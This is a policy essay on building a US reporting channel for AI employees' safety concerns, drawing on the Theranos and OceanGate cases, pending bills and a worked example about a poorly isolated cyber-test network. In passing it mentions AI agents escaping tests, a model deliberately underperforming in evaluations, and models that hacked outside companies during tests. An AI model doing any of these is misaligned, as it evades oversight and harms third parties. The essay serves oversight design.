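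The cases are more useful for showing that a regulator needs both expertise and the power to act. New York's regulators understood proficiency testing but could not close the laboratory in California. The Coast Guard had authority over vessels in American waters but few people who understood submersibles. CMS had both inspectors and the power to stop a laboratory's work, and it was the only one of the three known to have acted on an insider's complaint. It also had leverage because the company needed its certificate to stay in business, whereas nobody had certified or registered Titan.

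All three insiders faced serious consequences for speaking up. Shultz's parents spent more than $400,000 on lawyers when Theranos pursued him as a suspected source for The Wall Street Journal, and his relationship with his grandfather suffered. Months before Cheung wrote to CMS, the company's lawyers sent her a letter threatening to sue.

OceanGate sued Lochridge, accusing him of breaking a confidentiality agreement, partly by giving information to OSHA. A government lawyer thought OSHA could treat the suit as further retaliation, but an OSHA manager doubted that its lawyers could help until the investigation was over. OSHA never started the investigation, so Lochridge never got that help. Washington's supreme court had struck down the state's law against lawsuits meant to intimidate in 2015, and legislators did not replace it until 2021. Lochridge withdrew his complaint because of the emotional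 toll and the lack of progress, and told GeekWire in 2025 that "they let us down."

Lochridge's experience suggests that protection against retaliation does little good if it takes longer than an employee can wait. It also shows the risk of making a safety assessment depend on the employment case. When he dropped his claim, OSHA no longer had a reason to pursue the matter, even though the submersible was no safer.

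### Where the likeness to AI fails

A laboratory can check a doubtful blood result by rerunning the sample on an established machine, and an engineer can compare a viewport's certified depth with the planned depth of a dive. Inspectors have no equally trusted test for whether a model is hiding its capabilities, though they could check the poorly isolated network in Case A.

The people in danger also differ. Theranos endangered its patients and OceanGate endangered its passengers, but an AI agent that escapes from a test could harm people who have never dealt with its developer. Those people could not protect themselves by choosing another company, no matter how much the developer disclosed.

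Theranos is a poor model for AI in another way, because its managers deceived investors about whether its main product worked. Frontier models clearly work, and some developers warn publicly that they could be dangerous. OceanGate is a closer match in this respect. Rush made false claims about Titan's safety, but he trusted the vessel enough to ride in it, and he died when it imploded. An AI developer's managers could just as sincerely believe that a test is safe when their evaluator considers it reckless, and a regulator that looked only for fraud might find none.

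Stopping a frontier developer would also be a much bigger decision than stopping Theranos or OceanGate. Theranos's patients could use another laboratory, and OceanGate's customers didn't need to visit the Titanic. Businesses and government agencies rely on frontier models every day, so an official would rightly want strong evidence before ordering a company to withdraw one. Postponing a cyber test for a few days while someone checked the network would be far less disruptive.

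## What would a workable channel for technical AI concerns need?

A workable channel would need specialists who can assess a danger even when no one has broken the law, and the power to check the facts inside a company before harm occurs. It would also have to protect employees who report concerns, keep the company's secrets, and tell those employees the outcome. No US office does all of this. The bills before Congress in 2026 would mostly require companies to report incidents, and would not give employees an office where they could report concerns.

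### Eight features and the failures behind them

| Feature | Failure it would prevent | Support for it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority over dangers as well as violations | The SEC cannot act on Case A unless the company misled investors | The nuclear regulator accepts concerns that break no rule |
| Staff who can assess model evaluations | Nobody at OSHA was responsible for assessing the Titan's viewport | Specialist inspectors found serious faults at Theranos |
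| Secure handling of trade secrets and hazardous information | Employees withhold details, or rivals and criminals obtain them | Mostly judgement, though the nuclear regulator restricts what it writes about security |
| Anonymous two-way contact | Officials cannot ask an anonymous employee what she meant | The EU's tool has a secure inbox, but its results are unknown |
| Power to demand records, or to refer a case with a deadline | OSHA's email about the Titan never reached the Coast Guard employee | Laboratory inspectors could enter Theranos and read its records |
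| Protection that overrides confidentiality agreements | OceanGate sued David Lochridge partly for giving information to OSHA | The SEC has enforced a similar rule against a private company |
| Feedback to the employee | Lochridge never learned that the referral had failed | The nuclear regulator explains its conclusions by letter |
| Published totals | Outsiders cannot tell whether the SEC acted on the OpenAI complaint | A rise in reports led the nuclear regulator to a problem at St Lucie |

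These cases are good evidence that the failures happen, but weaker evidence that the eight features would prevent them at an AI company, because nobody has yet run a channel with all eight. The details below are therefore mostly matters of judgement.

The office should read any concern about the safety of a frontier model, because an employee who has to prove her case before anyone reads it may never send it, and a specialist can close a vague report in an hour. The office needs a higher threshold for using its powers. "Substantial and specific danger" would be a reasonable threshold, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee can meet it.

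Only a handful of companies train frontier models, which is a reason to keep a specialist AI office small. The nuclear regulator receives only about five reports a week, and an AI office might receive fewer. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, puts the annual pay of a highly qualified AI engineer at roughly $1 million, so ten of them would cost about $10 million a year. In quiet weeks, the engineers could analyse the incidents that companies report. Some cases, such as Case A, which is mainly about a computer network, would also need staff with less expensive skills.

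Companies will worry that reports could leak to their rivals. The office can limit the damage from a leak by collecting less information. It should never copy model weights or working attack tools into its own files. If it needs to see them, it should examine them on the company's premises. Its specialists will often have worked for one developer and may hope to work for another, so they should not handle cases about a recent employer or its close competitors. This rule would make it harder to staff a small office, but without it companies would have good reason to object.

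A secure inbox offers little anonymity to someone on a small team, but routine inspections would help. If officials checked a sample of cyber tests every month, managers could not assume that a visit meant someone had complained. US officials have no power to make such visits to AI developers.

Legal protection should extend to contractors and to people who test models for outside organisations, as LawAI recommends. It should also cover disclosing trade secrets in a confidential report about a danger, which the existing federal immunity does not.

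A whistleblower award paid out of fines would add little, because many reports of danger would lead to no fine. Congress could fund fixed awards instead, but that would encourage people to exaggerate. The nuclear regulator and NASA's aviation reporting system both receive a steady supply of reports without paying for them. AI employees may have much more to lose than most pilots or plant workers, particularly in unvested shares. Compensating employees fully for what they lose to retaliation would make more sense than rewarding them for reporting.

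The office should publish how many reports it receives, how quickly it assesses them, how many lead to an inspection and how many it substantiates. Because there are so few developers, figures for each company could reveal which employee made a report, so the office should share those figures only with congressional committees, in confidence.

### What LawAI and Congress have proposed

LawAI expects that a designated reporting office would give employees an obvious place to go, get their information to officials equipped to use it, and give companies less reason to fear for their secrets. LawAI also sees whistleblower laws as a cheap way for the government to gather information, which is a good argument for creating the office. But the office LawAI describes would receive and process reports and "perhaps" respond to them. The Titan case suggests that a response has to be compulsory, because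 OSHA received Lochridge's evidence and nobody assessed it.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a voluntary system for reporting AI incidents. He modelled it on aviation safety reporting, according to his office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) would give NIST a year to set it up. NIST would review the reports, identify causes and publish suitable cases in a database, after consulting the developer about any safety incident. The reports would be exempt from public records laws, and submitting one would not forfeit trade secret protection.

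In the aviation system, pilots and mechanics report to NASA as individuals, but Warner's bill invites reports from companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academic researchers. It does not mention employees reporting on their own and contains no retaliation protection. In one of its few references to developers' employees, the bill gives a new advisory board the job of recommending ways to evaluate the risks those employees pose.

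The definition of a safety incident in Warner's bill is better than California's for learning from near-misses because it covers an event that "materially increases the risk" that an AI system will endanger life, health, property or the environment, even if nobody is hurt. The evaluator in Case A might still have no incident to report, because the test has not happened yet. Even if NIST accepted her report, the bill would not require the agency to reply, inspect the network or alert anyone who could stop the test.

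The bill's prospects are poor. AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) lists no co-sponsors, although Republican Thom Tillis joined Warner on a similar bill from May 2024 (U.S. Senate, 2024).

Other proposals would make reporting compulsory for companies:

- The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), introduced by Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require certain developers to report incidents to the Commerce Department. They would have seven days after discovering an incident, and Commerce would have to tell Congress about the most serious threats within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS.
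- A Senate bill would give the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers 72 hours to report an acute national security risk, according to The Vanguard USA (2026).
- Anthropic's own draft bill would require developers to report major incidents to Commerce and to protect whistleblowers. Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains.

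These duties work only if the company notices the incident and admits to it. In Case C, where managers have hidden an AI agent's intrusion, Commerce would receive no report unless an employee sent one. Anthropic's proposal would help an outside evaluator who discovered the intrusion, but Baker Botts's summary leaves unclear what a developer's own staff could tell that evaluator. OpenAI's dispute with Tomek Korbak was about the same question.

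The House version of the annual defence bill comes closest to creating a channel for insiders. Lau and colleagues report that it would create an AI incident and vulnerability reporting programme with whistleblower protections, but only within the Defense Department.

### Case A, from report to decision

Suppose that Congress has created an office with all eight features. On Monday morning the evaluator in Case A learns that her company will run its cyber test on Friday, on a network she considers poorly isolated. She opens the office's secure form, which gives her a case number and a password for an inbox. She doesn't have to give her name. A useful report would fit on one page:

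- the company, the model and the time of the test;
- the fault, for example that a server supplying software to the test machines also has a live internet connection;
- how she knows, for example that she saw the server's settings herself;
- what the model can do and which outside systems it might reach;
- what her managers said when she objected;
- how many colleagues know about the fault.

The employee leaves source code, model weights and attack techniques out of her report. Knowing how many colleagues have the same information helps the office judge how easily her managers could identify her.

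A network engineer and a specialist in model evaluations read the report that day. To triage it, they need to know whether the test is imminent, whether it could harm outsiders, whether she has direct knowledge of the fault and what evidence would prove her wrong. They do not need to decide whether the model is dangerous in general. They also look for a way to approach the company without exposing her, and they ask her through the inbox whether anything filters the server's traffic. She replies that there is a filter, but that she has seen it let unapproved connections through.

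Some reports will be mistaken, and a few will be dishonest. A competitor might want to delay a rival's launch, or an employee might want revenge on a manager. The office cannot reliably detect motives, particularly in anonymous reports, so it should rely on checks that take little effort and do not depend on trusting the person who made the report. It should also expect most reports to end without a finding against the company, as most reactor allegations to the nuclear regulator do.

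On Tuesday two inspectors visit the company. They ask for records of every cyber test planned that month, to avoid singling out Friday's test. They compare the network diagram, firewall settings and connection logs with the company's list of approved destinations. Then, with no model loaded, they try to send a harmless message from a test machine to a server the office controls. If the message arrives, the network is not isolated.

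The inspectors can do all this without taking any of the model's files. Trying to send a message out of the test environment would probably have revealed a mistake that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. According to Lau and colleagues, what Anthropic called a "misunderstanding" with a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet, and Anthropic's models hacked three companies during cyber tests.

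Even if no message gets out, the network may still be unsafe, because a model might escape through an unknown vulnerability, as in the Hugging Face break-in. The inspectors should also ask how quickly staff would notice an escape and whether they could shut the model down.

If she had alleged that the company never ran an evaluation, the inspectors could look for records of it. A concern that the model had deliberately performed badly in an evaluation would be harder to check. Specialists would need to rerun the evaluation on the company's computers, and they might still disagree about the results.

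#### Who can order a delay

If the message gets through and inspectors show the company's managers the result, the company will probably postpone the test, because fixing the connection costs far less than hacking a third party. If the managers refuse, someone needs the power to delay the test.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, only the Commerce Department could act to stop a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. According to Baker Botts, the department would have to show that the model could foreseeably cause a catastrophe soon, with damage above $1 billion or more than 50 people killed or badly hurt. Wiblin complains in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that the Commerce Secretary would have to approve each case personally and prove that nothing less restrictive would work. The judge would not defer to the department's view, and an order would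 expire after 45 days.

Wiblin thinks this would make the brake much too hard to use. Some of these safeguards are reasonable when the government wants to withdraw a model that thousands of businesses rely on. They would be far too demanding in Case A, where the evaluator wants a few days' delay and could not prove that 50 people are at risk.

The more a pause would cost, the more evidence officials should need before ordering it. Suppose a three-day delay to fix the network would cost the company $1 million, and an escape would cause $100 million in damage. If the fix would prevent the escape, the delay is worthwhile whenever the chance of an escape is above 1%. Officials could only guess at these figures, but a short pause should require much weaker evidence than a ban because it would cost the company much less.

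A senior inspector could therefore have the power to postpone a single test for up to 72 hours if they gave technical reasons in writing. The company could appeal to a judge the same day, and only a judge could extend the delay. British safety inspectors can already ban an activity immediately, but no country is known to have used such a power on an AI test.

#### If she is wrong

Now suppose the message does not get through, and the logs show that the filter has blocked every unapproved connection. The evaluator had misread the filter's settings. The inspectors tell the company they found no fault, and the test goes ahead on Friday. They explain to her through the inbox what they checked and why they disagree. If she has new evidence, a different specialist can review it once.

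She should keep her protection because she had a reasonable basis for her concern, though someone who knowingly lied should lose it. The company has lost perhaps a day of an engineer's time and gained an independent check of its network. If the office punished honest mistakes, it would mainly hear from people who were already certain, often after something had gone wrong.

### Who should run it?

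| Host | Could it assess Case A? | Could it inspect or delay the test? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Commerce Department's AI centre | Yes | Only with new powers | Relies on developers' cooperation |
| New regulator | Yes, after hiring specialists | Yes, if Congress gave it the power | Could take years to set up |
| Industry body | Yes | Yes, if its rules bind its members | The companies help to govern it |
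| Neutral recipient | Yes, with the right staff | No | Someone else must act on urgent reports |
| State office | Only with more specialists | Could investigate, but would probably need a court to stop the test | Congress could override state AI laws |

The Commerce Department's AI centre already has many of the specialists. Thomas suggests building a regulator around the centre's staff who test frontier models. He would move them out of NIST because it is not a regulatory agency, though they could stay in the Commerce Department. He recognises that Commerce traditionally promotes industry's interests, but considers the alternatives worse.

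A new agency could have whatever powers and staff an AI channel needs. Thomas calls it the cleanest option but the hardest to get through Congress. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed a National AI Charter Authority that would license smaller AI companies, oversee compliance and manage federal testing. Her proposal is a framework and not yet a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Employees with concerns about tests in 2027 would need a channel before such an agency could be set up.

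The Trump administration has considered an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices US brokers under the SEC's supervision. Claims Journal reported in July 2026 that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan and that the new body would also report to the SEC. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had published a similar idea that week. Officials have since circulated a draft executive order, but it has stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

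An industry body could pay the salaries that specialists expect, which Thomas doubts Congress would allow for civil servants. Under his design, the body's own staff would audit developers throughout each model's life, including models used only inside the company. Each developer would also appoint safety officers, who would form a committee that could contact the body's board directly. The officers could need a licence that stayed valid if they changed jobs, so they might risk less by defying an employer.

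This would help a safety officer more than it would help the evaluator in Case A, whose managers might be the people the company appoints. She might also hesitate to report to a body whose board includes industry executives. Fortune (2026) notes that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly criticised FINRA, and that such bodies can at least appear to have conflicts of interest. Thomas would give independent members a majority, but they should also have sole control over employees' reports, and no executive should see them. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, sees OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers as a warning about self-policing in general.

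An industry body like FINRA would also have a legal drawback, because it would not be part of the government. The federal trade secret immunity and California's whistleblower law protect reports to government officials or agencies. Unless Congress extended those protections to the new body, employees could lose them by reporting there, even though it would have the best engineers.

A neutral recipient like NASA's aviation system would suit lessons that several developers could use, such as a common mistake in setting up test networks. It could not help with Case A unless it had a duty to pass urgent reports to someone with the power to act.

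One advantage of state offices is that some already accept reports. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has invited AI workers to report unsafe conduct confidentially through a new portal (Laguerre, 2026, *New York Opens Portal for Unsafe AI Reports Now Available*). California may add powers to its existing hotline. In November it published recommendations for AI legislation that include ways for the state to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). But an attorney general's office employs mostly lawyers and would need to borrow or hire people who could inspect a test network.

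### Cooperation and investigation

The Commerce Department's AI centre relies on developers' consent to test their models. If the centre also investigated complaints from their employees, companies might offer it less access or tell it less about their failures. The public could then lose more from weaker testing than it gained from the investigations.

How much companies would withdraw is uncertain. They have continued to work with the White House on their voluntary accord while the FTC investigates some of them. The two efforts share an official, Andrew Ferguson, who leads the FTC and is a vice-chair of the Super Intelligence Force (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). This suggests that an investigation need not end cooperation, but it is only one example, and companies have stronger reasons to stay on good terms with the White House than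 with a small testing centre.

To encourage reporting, aviation has NASA collect reports and the Federal Aviation Administration enforce the rules. Warner's bill would copy this only in part. NIST would receive voluntary incident reports, but it would also have to notify the attorney general when a developer released a frontier model without first giving the National Security Agency access to it. The developer would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. Developers might therefore hesitate to tell NIST about an embarrassing incident.

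Under a better rule, the government could promise not to penalise a company for what it volunteers promptly, while investigators remained free to act on what employees report. If the company and an employee both reported the same incident, the company would avoid a penalty only if it had come forward before officials contacted it. Managers would then have a reason to report quickly, because any employee might do so first.

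A new office in the Commerce Department, with its own legal powers, is probably the most practical host for the channel. It could borrow the AI centre's specialists for individual cases, but the people who negotiate access to models should not see employees' reports or decide what to do about them. This is a judgement about what Congress might pass and how soon. A new regulator would be better if it could open as quickly.

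Any federal office would be open to political misuse. Thomas notes that the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, so even a nominally independent agency would offer limited protection. An administration could use complaints to harass a developer it disliked, or ignore complaints about one it favoured. This is plausible, since Claims Journal reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both objected to the government's 2026 restrictions on their models as excessive.

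Congress could reduce the risk by limiting the office to dangers to health, safety and security, which would keep it out of arguments about a chatbot's political opinions. Career specialists should decide which reports to pursue and record their reasons, and an inspector general should review a sample of the cases they close. Employees should also keep their protection if they report to a state office instead, in case the federal office ignores them for political reasons.
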